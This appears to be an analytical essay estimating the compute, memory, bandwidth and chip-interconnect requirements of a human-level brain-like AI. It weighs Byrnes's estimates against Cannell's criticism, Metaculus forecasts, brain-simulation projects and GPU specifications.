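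Byrnes's count also doesn't separately include the computation needed to determine when neurons fire. Carlsmith's default for this, the Izhikevich model, needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s alone, ten times Byrnes's ceiling. So 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough only if the AI doesn't need to update a detailed model of every neuron each millisecond. Byrnes is more explicit about learning, which he considers essential to do continuously. But he guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve adjusting the brain's less likely hypotheses about the world, and that the cortex changes only when something unexpected happens.

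He admits that he gives the factor of 100 "without justification". He would also subtract a little for functions such as smell, and a larger but unknown amount because evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to doing science.

### Checking the result against existing programs

The RTX 4090 has a peak speed of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's ceiling. At 30% utilisation it would deliver only 2.5 × 10¹³, which is a quarter of the ceiling but at least 25 times what his full chain of steps requires. His claim that one card is enough therefore depends on some of the further savings being real. One reader of his post objected that the card approaches its peak only when multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and that forcing the brain's sparse connections into that form would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This objection is weaker if the program contains no virtual synapses, which again depends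 on the redesign.

Language models are some evidence that many tasks need less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) compares a ten-year-old's brain, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with a leading language model that uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 50 tokens per second, the model would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In June 2026 Fable, one of Anthropic's models, finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which is not far from a ten-year-old's time, according to the same post. However, finishing one game falls far short of inventing new science.

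Byrnes makes a similar comparison with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. He guesses that about 10% of the cortex does the kind of linguistic and conceptual work that GPT-3 does, and that one thought takes about 0.3 seconds. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that part would use 3 × 10¹² operations per thought. He estimates that GPT-3 uses a tenth as many, 3 × 10¹¹, to process a token and learn from it. A reader put GPT-3's figure closer to 8 × 10¹¹, which is about a quarter of the cortex figure.

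Both versions suggest that the ceiling is higher than necessary, but the same comparison casts doubt on the bottom of his chain, 10¹¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. At that rate, the language share would have only 3 × 10⁹ operations per thought, at least a hundred times fewer than GPT-3. The whole AI would also need only a fiftieth of the computing power of the single language-model stream described earlier, which runs at 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A much better algorithm might manage that, but no existing program shows that it's possible.

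### The pocket calculator and the games console

To explain the factor of 100, Byrnes describes two ways to multiply two numbers on a laptop. The laptop's processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles. Or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, tracking thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors while the simulated chip does the multiplication. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer. He thinks simulating neurons to run the brain's algorithm would be wasteful in the same way.

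In December 2025 he added an example from a 2011 article in *Ars Technica* about the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to get his emulator to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the original. Less faithful emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, and the games were playable, though some needed special patches and pixels were sometimes wrong. An emulator that simulated every transistor was too slow to run even *Pong*, from 1972, on the fastest computer available in 2011.

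In this case, giving up perfect accuracy cut the required clock speed by a factor of 120. This is close to Byrnes's 100 only by coincidence, since the saving depends on the machine, the accuracy required and how well the new hardware suits the job.

In both examples, somebody also already understood how the machine worked. People knew how to multiply long before they built calculators, and an emulator's programmer can look up what each of the console's instructions does. No such description exists for the brain. The examples show that knowing the algorithm can save a lot of computation, but not how much it would save for the brain.

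There is also some risk of counting the same saving twice. A transistor-by-transistor simulation resembles a model that tracks every neuron's voltages and ion channels, for which Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives 10²² FLOP/s. Counting one addition per synaptic event instead already lowers this to 10¹³ FLOP/s. Any further 100-fold reduction has to come from a simpler way to do what whole groups of neurons do.

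A saving of that size is possible in principle. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 512 bits. A program that spent one operation on each of those bits would need hundreds of operations for a multiplication that a modern chip does in one. But the chip can do this only because it has a built-in multiplier, and no one knows whether it has built-in operations equally well suited to the brain's algorithm.

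In the cortex, about 100 neighbouring neurons form a tightly connected group called a minicolumn. Byrnes's best guess is that a programmer could replace each minicolumn with a single unit of code. If running that unit took no more computation than simulating one neuron, this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100. He stresses that nobody really knows what a minicolumn does.

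Byrnes also thinks people make the wrong comparison when they ask how hard it is for a chip to imitate a neuron. The brain's high-level algorithm presumably builds models of the world, searches them and combines them. Neither neurons nor transistors do any of this directly, so both need awkward workarounds. He believes the entire cerebellum is a workaround for how slowly neurons pass signals. A chip wouldn't have that problem, but it might have others.

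### Byrnes's odds and his doubts

Byrnes gives two probabilities for an AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann:

- 75% that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with one RTX 4090, is enough to run it at human speed or faster
- 85% that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 is enough to run it at 20% of human speed or faster

Both refer to a time about three years after researchers widely know how to build such an AI. He would shorten that period if AIs were helping with the work, and lengthen it if the method were secret and few people could improve it. The odds for 2033 also assume that nothing disrupts the chip industry, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's factories.

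The second claim is much easier to satisfy than the first. Running at a fifth of human speed needs a fifth of the computing power, so if a 2033 PC were only ten times faster than the 2023 one, the second claim could hold even if the AI needed 50 times as much computing power as the first claim allows. Yet he is only ten percentage points more confident in the second claim. Most of his doubt must therefore concern errors far larger than a factor of 50, which fits his list of ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

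He thinks the most likely problem is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses to save computation. They could still reach human-level AI by using much more hardware, and might not discover the principle within the next few years. His next worry is a problem he hasn't thought of, and his third is that the AI might need much more memory than the 10 to 100 gigabytes he estimates for stored knowledge. He thinks it less likely that researchers will find a needlessly complicated algorithm and fail to notice which small part makes it work. He expects someone would simplify it within three years.

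Byrnes lowered his odds slightly after reading criticism from Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI hardware who thinks memory requirements will mean using far more cards. In June 2024 Byrnes corrected parts of his argument about memory but kept his odds at 75% and 85%. These odds are personal judgements. His calculation distinguishes a redesigned algorithm from simulated neurons only by a factor of 100, which he doesn't justify.

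### Whether engineers can match evolution

Some people expect engineers to improve greatly on the brain, because evolution improves designs only through small changes that help immediately, and it barely selected for the ability to write computer code or invent technology.

In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Christiano used chess to illustrate how large the gain could be. He said a program can play better than any human with something much smaller than an insect's brain, though people once thought chess used all of a player's intelligence. As a rough check, Byrnes compared a superhuman chess network, which he believes has fewer than 50 million parameters, with a honeybee's brain, which has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science uses the human brain better than chess does, though nobody knows by how much. He considered it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow,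 but designed for science, would do science much better than people.

Others expect engineers to remain far less efficient than evolution for a long time. They think the brain contains much finely adjusted machinery, produced by millions of lifetimes of trial and error, that programmers would have to rediscover. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* calls current AI designs "very crude" and doubts that language models incorporate hundreds of millions of carefully optimised decisions. It also notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. This is good evidence that people learn from less experience than current AI does, but weaker evidence about runtime compute, because an AI could need more examples without needing more operations per second.

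Byrnes mostly rejects this second view. He thinks a small team could find the necessary adjustments by experiment. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) adds that the brain's basic design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and that humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. One commenter replied that parts of the algorithm may not be in the genes, because other biological machinery could construct them as the brain develops.

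He isn't very sympathetic to the more optimistic view either. When people propose better ways to organise intelligence, he usually finds that the brain already works that way or has a better design. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* describes brains as reasonably Pareto-efficient, meaning that an engineer could improve one feature, such as speed, only by making another worse. Byrnes's factor of 100 would be hard to achieve if that were true of the computation itself, but a design that is efficient for neurons need not be efficient for silicon. One commenter on the essay expected software alone to bring one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before better hardware became necessary.

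### A 1995 home computer or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested much lower computing requirements than Byrnes. In a conversation quoted in Byrnes's post, he said that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human engineers could eventually run such a mind on a home computer from 1995, though they might need a hundred or even a thousand years to come close.

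Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. One critic objected that a 286 is too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video, which Byrnes finds plausible. He also suspects that the 286's 16-megabyte memory limit is too small to hold the knowledge needed to do what people do. Home processors in 1995 ran at around 100 megahertz, so at one operation per cycle they would be about a thousand times too slow for even the 10¹¹ FLOP/s at the bottom of his chain.

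Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave far higher estimates than Byrnes. When he wrote his post, the median among 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, measured five years after its first demonstration, which is 3,000 times his ceiling. He appears to have been citing Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019). By November 2025, that question had 126 forecasters and a median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the estimate had changed little over three years of progress in AI.

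Metaculus forecasters disagree widely. The middle half of their forecast runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a factor of more than 100,000. They give a 7% chance to anything below 10¹² FLOP/s, where most of the range from Byrnes's full chain lies, and 4% to anything above 10²⁶. His ceiling of 10¹⁴ is somewhat below the lower quartile, so the forecasters consider a requirement that low unlikely but not absurd.

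The question also covers machines that Byrnes excludes. According to a summary of the original version of *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019), the AI could be a full brain emulation, a program that passes a strict Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), or a system that matches human intelligence in some other way. An emulation could easily need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more. Byrnes suggests that a very large language model might also qualify even if it couldn't invent new science, and that some forecasters may have assumed algorithms won't improve much.

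Anthony Aguirre, who wrote the question, had a different reason for a high number. He would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain's computation within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing information. Byrnes answers with the example of an axon, which uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike. Moving a signal from one place to another erases no information, so in principle it requires no minimum amount of energy. This doesn't show how efficient the rest of the neuron is, but it means we can't presume that evolution came close to the limit.

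### First versions and improved versions

Byrnes gives his odds for AI after three years of improvement, so someone could accept his figure for a mature AI and still expect the first human-level system to need one of the world's largest computing clusters. A government might then have time to act before cheaper versions appeared.

Byrnes doubts that the first version must be so large. Researchers run many more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or university group might discover the crucial algorithm. That group would probably try to reach human level with the computers it already had before raising money for bigger ones. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he also expects developers to make the easy efficiency gains early, while the system still looks unimpressive. He argues that nobody would choose to wait a year for a training run if a few months of work could make the same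 run much faster.

Past progress in AI suggests a slower pace. In the conversation with Yudkowsky, the researcher Richard Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms had made training image-recognition networks 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, efficiency would improve only fivefold in three years, and a hundredfold improvement would take more than eight years. These figures for training are only a rough guide to how fast the computing power needed to run a new kind of AI would fall. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long series of improvements to language models comes from their reliance on data and computing power, and wouldn't carry over to a brain-like AI.

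The 2025 essay makes the stronger claim that one gaming card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. It doesn't recalculate the hardware needed to run one, and refers readers to the earlier post for that. Its guess for the research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence is 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions in the scenario *AI 2027*.

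The training claim fits the bottom of Byrnes's chain much better than his ceiling. If the AI needed 20 years of human-like experience at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, training would take about 24 years on an RTX 4090 at peak speed. At 10¹¹ FLOP/s, it would take about nine days. Byrnes expects training to last perhaps a couple of weeks, partly because developers could divide the work among many chips. Training that quickly on one card would require either nearly all the savings in his chain, including most of the factor of 100, or an AI that learns from far less experience than a person does.

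Some readers doubted that an algorithm that needs far less computing power remains to be found. In the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1*, one cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also noted that several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, but not much better, so most further progress might come from making networks larger. Even so, a language model already runs on less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per stream, so a system built this way could grow about twentyfold before it passed Byrnes's ceiling.

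### Hardware limits and the 2026 post

*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a post from May 2026, considers what would follow if governments limited hardware to prevent dangerous AI. It cites a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to restrict hardware capable of 15,840 trillion FLOP/s (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶) or more. That is enough to run roughly 160 human-speed AIs at Byrnes's ceiling. The post acknowledges that MIRI probably chose its limit to prevent superintelligence, not human-level AI.

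It mainly argues that an ethical AI probably needs more hardware than the smallest possible AI, because a designer could shrink an ethical system by removing the parts that work out whom its actions would harm. A hardware limit set between the two sizes would block the ethical system but allow the unethical one. One commenter replied that an AI built without a known method for making it ethical would almost certainly be unethical anyway, so a lower limit would give up very little.

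The post gives no new estimate of either size. Its author agrees with Yudkowsky and Byrnes that a current high-end PC, or something weaker, can probably run a human-level AI. If they are right, a limit low enough to prevent human-level AI would have to cover computers people already have at home. Byrnes cites a figure of 130,000 RTX 4090s sold by the time he wrote, mostly to individuals.

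## Memory and memory bandwidth

A graphics card that can do enough arithmetic for a human-equivalent AI may still be unable to run it, because the AI doesn't fit in the card's memory or the card reads that memory too slowly to keep its arithmetic units busy. One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimated that simulating a brain takes 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which 17 of Nvidia's H100 cards could supply at peak speed. Allowing for wasted capacity raised this to as many as 48 cards, with 3.84 terabytes of memory between them. But storing one byte for each connection in the simulated brain would take 68 terabytes, about 18 times what the cards hold.

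Byrnes thinks an AI has to store only what it has learned, which he now puts at no more than 100 gigabytes. Storing a byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, which he would not do, would take 100 terabytes, a thousand times as much. An RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes, so 100 gigabytes would need five cards and 100 terabytes would need more than 4,000.

### Bytes per synapse

Storing the strength of a synapse takes about a byte or less. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, cites measurements of about 5 bits per synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. It also cites research in which artificial networks needed 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, though a trained network can run on fewer.

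A simulation usually also has to record where each connection goes. Simulators store connections as lists rather than as a grid with a row for every sending neuron and a column for every receiving one. For 86 billion neurons, that grid would have about 7 × 10²¹ cells, nearly all of them empty because each neuron connects to only a few thousand others. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) extends GeNN, a GPU simulator that gives each neuron a row listing the index numbers of the neurons it sends signals to. The order within a row doesn't matter, so the program can delete a connection by moving the last entry into its place.

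These index numbers can take more memory than the strengths. Telling 86 billion neurons apart requires a 37-bit number, or about five bytes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* reduces this to two bytes by dividing the neurons into groups and numbering them separately within each group. Its format adds four bytes for the strength and one for the delay before a spike arrives, for a total of seven bytes per synapse.

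Synapses that learn take more memory to simulate because activity constantly modifies them. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that a simulation on Japan's K computer used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire.

| What the program stores | Bytes per synapse | Terabytes for 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, at 5 bits | 0.6 | 63 |
| Strength, at 8 bits | 1 | 100 |
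| Strength, delay and target | 7 | 700 |
| Synapse that can learn, K computer | 24 | 2,400 |

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes for a human brain, or 10 to 30 bytes per synapse, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses. Their models leave out long-term learning, which would raise the total. Less precise numbers and a simpler wiring plan could reduce the memory needed, but a program that stores a separate strength for every synapse will still need roughly 60 to 100 terabytes.

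### How much a person has learned

Byrnes starts from a language model instead. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers, and he guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 gigabytes with little loss of performance. He also guesses that the model contains 100 times as much information about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on as any one person knows. The parts of the cortex that store this kind of knowledge make up roughly 10% of it, so for the whole cortex:

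100 gigabytes ÷ 100 ÷ 0.1 = 10 gigabytes

As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes. That rate seemed, if anything, too high to him. Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, 10 gigabytes is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

The division by 100 is the weakest step. Cannell found it implausible that GPT-3 knows so much more than people do when people are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's advantage is mainly in working out how to do unfamiliar things, which he thinks depends more on how the brain learns than on how much it has stored. For the other 90% of the cortex, he points to programs that already recognise speech, analyse images or control robots reasonably well, and he believes engineers could compress each of them to less than a gigabyte. Those programs fall short of people at some of these skills,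 so their size is only a rough guide.

Byrnes's best explanation for why the brain uses a thousand synapses to store one bit is that a synapse also calculates. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to store that fact everywhere it is used. For example, the visual cortex consists of many small patches that each process a different part of the scene, and each patch has to learn to detect edges separately. A computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. However, the visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, and Byrnes has no equally clear explanation for most of the rest.

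In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised 9,000 to 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates the text would take about 3 gigabytes if a program stored a reference to each word instead of its letters. That would still fit within 10 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered what the pages looked like. Byrnes is now comfortable only with an upper limit of 100 gigabytes.

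He says the change has little effect on his conclusions, but it does matter for a single card. An RTX 4090 can hold 10 gigabytes but not 100. A PC's main memory could hold the rest, though the card would read it much more slowly, so this would work only if the AI rarely used most of its stored knowledge.

The AI also has to keep track of what it is currently doing. Byrnes considers this short-term information small because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons. But one byte per neuron would take 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for everything a person has learned. The total would fall to 0.2 gigabytes if, as he expects, a programmer can replace each group of about 100 neurons with a single unit of code, and each unit takes one byte.

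### Room for ideas that turn out to be wrong

Byrnes also admitted in 2024 that he had conflated the amount of information a system has stored with the amount it could store. For example, a language model with 100 billion randomly initialized parameters that has been trained on a single token has an enormous capacity but contains almost no useful information.

Spare capacity seems to help with learning. Byrnes suggests that a small part of the cortex holds the beliefs a person acts on, while the rest tracks a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would explain why training a large model and then compressing it, which can discard the failed hypotheses, often works better than training a small one from the start.

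An AI that keeps learning can't throw away its hypotheses, because it may need them later. Byrnes expects them to matter in fewer than 1% of synaptic events, so he thinks the AI could usually work from a compact record of its main beliefs. The AI would then rarely read the hypotheses, but it would still have to store them. If they took up most of the capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses, the storage requirement would be back near 100 terabytes.

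Another commenter on his post similarly objected that starting from the information in a 2022 language model assumes such a model already has enough capacity for human-level language, which the commenter considers the hardest part of the question. No experiment has yet shown how much spare capacity a brain-like AI would need to learn as well as a person. This uncertainty affects the memory estimate far more than the change from 10 to 100 gigabytes does.

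### Reading the memory fast enough

Cannell accepts that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, which matches Byrnes's ceiling, but he denies that one RTX 4090 could handle them.

One problem is that the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell, a reader, objected that forcing them into dense blocks of numbers would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He estimates that even within small areas of the cortex, at least nine in ten possible connections don't exist. Blocks containing 10¹⁴ real synapses would therefore need 10¹⁵ entries, and he assumes that the card updates all of them 100 times per second.

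Most of the work of updating each synapse 100 times per second would be unnecessary, because on Carlsmith's figures a synapse receives a spike at most about once per second. A program could process only the spikes that arrive, but it would then be limited by memory bandwidth, the other problem Cannell raises. For each spike, the card has to read the synapse's strength from memory and may use it for just one addition. At about one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second require 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so Cannell concludes that one copy would need about 100 of them.

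CerebroSim, the whole-brain simulation on the supercomputer LineShine, suggests that a byte per operation isn't too pessimistic for a program with individual synapses. Feng and colleagues put the synapses in the fastest memory, stored all the synapses from one neuron together, and had the processor fetch the next synapse while working on the current one. Reading memory was still most of the work of delivering spikes. The fast memory on the nodes they used can supply about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second, roughly six bytes for every operation the simulation performed. The simulation may not have used all that bandwidth, and a program written for fewer, better-connected chips might do better.

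Moving this much data also uses a lot of power. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a GPU system would need about 300 kilowatts to read 10¹⁵ bits, roughly a byte per synapse, 100 times a second. Reading each synapse only once a second would reduce this to 3 kilowatts.

### Memories that stay unread

Byrnes rejects the assumption that the program has to read data for every synapse. If the AI's knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 can read all of it 100 times per second. He considers this very likely to be enough for thinking at human speed, though he has no tight argument for it. At his later limit of 100 gigabytes, the rate falls to ten times per second, or three times during a thought lasting 0.3 seconds.

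He also doubts that the AI would need to read all of its memory each time. He imagines someone who sees a painting and doesn't connect it with a drawing a friend made years ago until the friend mentions the drawing. If the brain compared everything it sees with everything it remembers, the person wouldn't need the reminder. He concludes that most memories stay inactive until another thought leads to them.

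The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Language models, including those that read every parameter for every token, also often fail to use a fact until the user gives them a hint. So a memory can fail to come to mind even when the hardware has read it. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token and still answer well, which is better evidence that a program can leave much of its knowledge unread. But nobody has shown that this would work for an AI that reasons and learns like a person.

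### Does compact storage need more computation?

Cannell argues that Byrnes can't reduce the memory without increasing the arithmetic. His example is a NeRF, a small neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene in its parameters. The computer has to use every parameter to calculate the colour of a single point. Storing the same scene in a branching index or a table takes far more memory, but each lookup reads only a few entries. Cannell thinks the brain works like the large table and a language model like the compact network.

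Byrnes replied with his comparison of GPT-3 and the language areas of the cortex. If the brain uses extra synapses to save operations, it should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3, but by his estimates it needs ten times as many.

Cannell's figures change the result. If the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second instead of 10¹⁴, the language areas use 3 × 10¹¹ per thought, less than half of the 8 × 10¹¹ that he counts for GPT-3. Byrnes allows for 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, so his range includes both answers. The comparison also relies on a guess that one token is equivalent to one thought. It can't show whether the brain's extra synapses save operations.

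Besides saved operations, Cannell cites learning efficiency. He estimates that the brain's language areas learn from at most a hundredth as much text as GPT-3 did, and says a larger network can learn more from each example. Synapses are plentiful in the brain and experience is scarce, while AI developers have plenty of text and limited memory. Byrnes calls this argument coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong, because he expects brain-like learning rules to account for much of the difference.

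Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about how similar language models are to the brain. Cannell cites studies in which the activity inside language models partly matched recordings from people's brains, and considers it settled that the two compute mostly the same things. Another reader thought one of the studies supported a much weaker claim. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about researchers who know only one type of image-recognition network. They would find that it matched the visual cortex in many ways, even if the cortex used a different and more efficient type.

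Cannell shows that some problems involve a trade-off between memory and computation, but he doesn't show that the brain has found the best balance. Nor does he show that an AI would need to keep an entry for each synapse, which his figure of 100 cards depends on. Byrnes shows at most that a person's knowledge might be small once compressed, not that an AI could think and learn directly from the compressed version. Their arguments leave open whether one copy would be limited by arithmetic or by memory.

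### Sharing each read among many users

Companies that run language models reduce the bandwidth problem by batching, which means serving many users at once. When a graphics card serves one user, it reads each parameter from memory for every token and does only two operations with it. An RTX 4090 can do about 83 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so if each parameter takes one byte, its arithmetic units are busy only about 2% of the time. With around 40 users, the card can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, which keeps its arithmetic units fully occupied.

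At 50 tokens per second, one stream from the 2026 language model with 49 billion active parameters would use only 6% of an RTX 4090's peak arithmetic. But at one byte per parameter, it would need to read 2.5 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory, two and a half times what the card can manage. Batching only partly solves this, because the model also keeps a separate record of each user's conversation. Batching also helps less when different users' tokens need different parameters.

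*Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but would have less than a thousandth of the memory required. Storing the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run 1,000 copies at once. A company with enough customers to use all those copies would need an average of one GPU per copy, but a person who wanted only one copy would still need all 1,000 GPUs.

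This works only while the copies have the same synaptic strengths. If each copy learns from its own experience, the strengths diverge, and a value read for one copy is wrong for the others. In the worst case, 1,000 copies would need 1,000 complete sets of synapses and could not share any memory reads.

The program could save most of the benefit by keeping one shared set and a separate list of changes for each copy:

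output = (shared strengths × input) + (the copy's own changes × input)

The card can batch work on the shared set across all the copies, but not work on each copy's own changes. If those changes took up 1% as much memory as the shared set, each copy would need an extra terabyte. Developers could combine what the copies learn and update the shared set every night, but then the copies wouldn't remain separate individuals with their own memories.

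A single copy cannot share memory reads with other copies. Byrnes hopes it would seldom need to update its less likely hypotheses, but even his limit of 1% could matter. At Cannell's 10¹⁴ bytes per second, 1% is 10¹² bytes per second, the entire bandwidth of an RTX 4090. At the lower end of Byrnes's range for synaptic events, 1% would be a tenth of that. Learning also adds traffic by writing new values back to memory. Byrnes has said that thinking this through made him take memory bandwidth more seriously as a possible constraint, although he still expects researchers to find ways around it.

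### Regenerating connections instead of storing them

Izhikevich's simulation and CerebroSim both saved memory by regenerating connections when needed instead of storing them. This is possible because computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the program calculates the seed from a neuron's index number, it produces the same targets, delays and strengths for that neuron's connections every time.

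The program can find a neuron's connections without testing every possible target. If a neuron connects to one in every thousand targets, testing each one would take about 1,000 random draws per connection. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes drawing the distance to the next connection instead, which takes one draw per connection. However, the usual way to draw that distance requires a logarithm, which is slow to calculate on a GPU.

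In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses. According to his website, which *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* quotes, simulating one second took 50 days on 27 processors, more than four million times slower than real time. That was far too few processors for a network of that size, so the delay doesn't show how much regenerating the synapses slowed the simulation.

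James Knight and Thomas Nowotny at the University of Sussex later used the method on a single GPU. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes their model of a macaque monkey's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. At seven bytes each, the synapses would have taken about 170 gigabytes, seven times the card's memory. The card needed 7.7 to 8.4 minutes to simulate one second, 35% less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. Feng and colleagues report that regenerating connections in CerebroSim had a negligible effect on its running time, partly because they designed a fast random-number generator for LineShine's processors.

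An AI would have to store the synaptic strengths it had learned, because it couldn't regenerate them, but it could regenerate the wiring. In the seven-byte format, regenerating the wiring would save the three bytes for the target and delay. But even at one byte per strength, 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes.

The AI could also start with random synaptic strengths and store only the ones that learning had changed. At seven bytes per change, Byrnes's 100 gigabytes would hold about 14 billion changes, enough for 0.014% of the synapses. Nobody knows whether a lifetime of learning could fit into so few changes. Regenerating the unchanged strengths would also add computation. If it took ten operations per synaptic event, 10¹⁴ events per second would need another 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 12 times the peak of an RTX 4090.

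### Links between chips

An AI too large for one card also has to send data over links between cards. Zanichelli and colleagues consider these links and memory capacity the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain, partly because processors have improved much faster than the hardware around them. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Peak FLOP/s have grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links. Over 20 years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and link speed by 29.

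Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, and El Capitan now has 5,400. That is a 540-fold increase, while processing speed rose about 42,000-fold.

A program can reduce the traffic between cards by storing each synapse on the same card as the neuron that receives its signals. The cards then exchange only spikes. If 86 billion neurons each fire once per second and a five-byte number identifies each neuron, the spikes total 4.3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second. That is less than half of what one RTX 4090 can read from its own memory in a second, but a neuron's targets may be spread across many cards, each of which needs a copy of the spike.

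The network's cost depends heavily on this design. Michael Andregg, the founder of a company building optical computers, said in a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute that estimates for brain emulation often overlook communication. He put the price of networking equipment at about $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, enough equipment to carry each spike once would cost about $34,000, or $3.4 million if spikes had to reach 100 cards on average. Keeping strongly connected neurons on the same card would reduce the number of copies sent between cards.

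Small messages also waste the network's capacity. In CerebroSim, the average message was 357 bytes, whereas links usually approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues combined messages travelling in the same direction. Because spikes took an average of 76 time steps to travel through the modelled brain, the team could also send messages while the processors kept calculating. These changes made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods.

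Running in real time would be harder because there is less time to hide delays. A program with steps of a tenth of a millisecond has to complete 10,000 steps every second, and some spikes may have to arrive before the next step begins. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found link delays and memory bandwidth were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron simulation it examined, from simple to detailed. Simulation software is also less mature than the software for training AI across many chips. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) says that no GPU simulator reported so far for simple spiking neurons had both scaled to whole clusters and been accurate enough for neuroscientists. It proposes that each GPU build its own part of the network and the lists it needs to exchange spikes.

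Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain's design, avoid some of this traffic by placing memory next to the circuits that use it and by doing most of their work only when spikes arrive. But the chips still have to store every synapse. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic systems, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Point systems, which would still need to exchange spikes with one another.

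## Cards, watts and cost for one copy at human speed

Dividing the arithmetic, storage and data traffic that one copy of an AI needs by what one card can supply gives three ratios, and the largest is the number of cards required. If storage has the largest ratio, for example, a card with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not reduce that number.

### What the cards can do

Four Nvidia cards cover the range from a home computer to a new data centre. The RTX 4090 is the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate. Its successor, the RTX 5090, was still in the current generation in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*. The H100 is an older data-centre card that many companies rent out by the hour. Rubin is the newest data-centre chip, and Nvidia says it is in full production.

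| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 SXM | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s, 16-bit, dense blocks | 1.65 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
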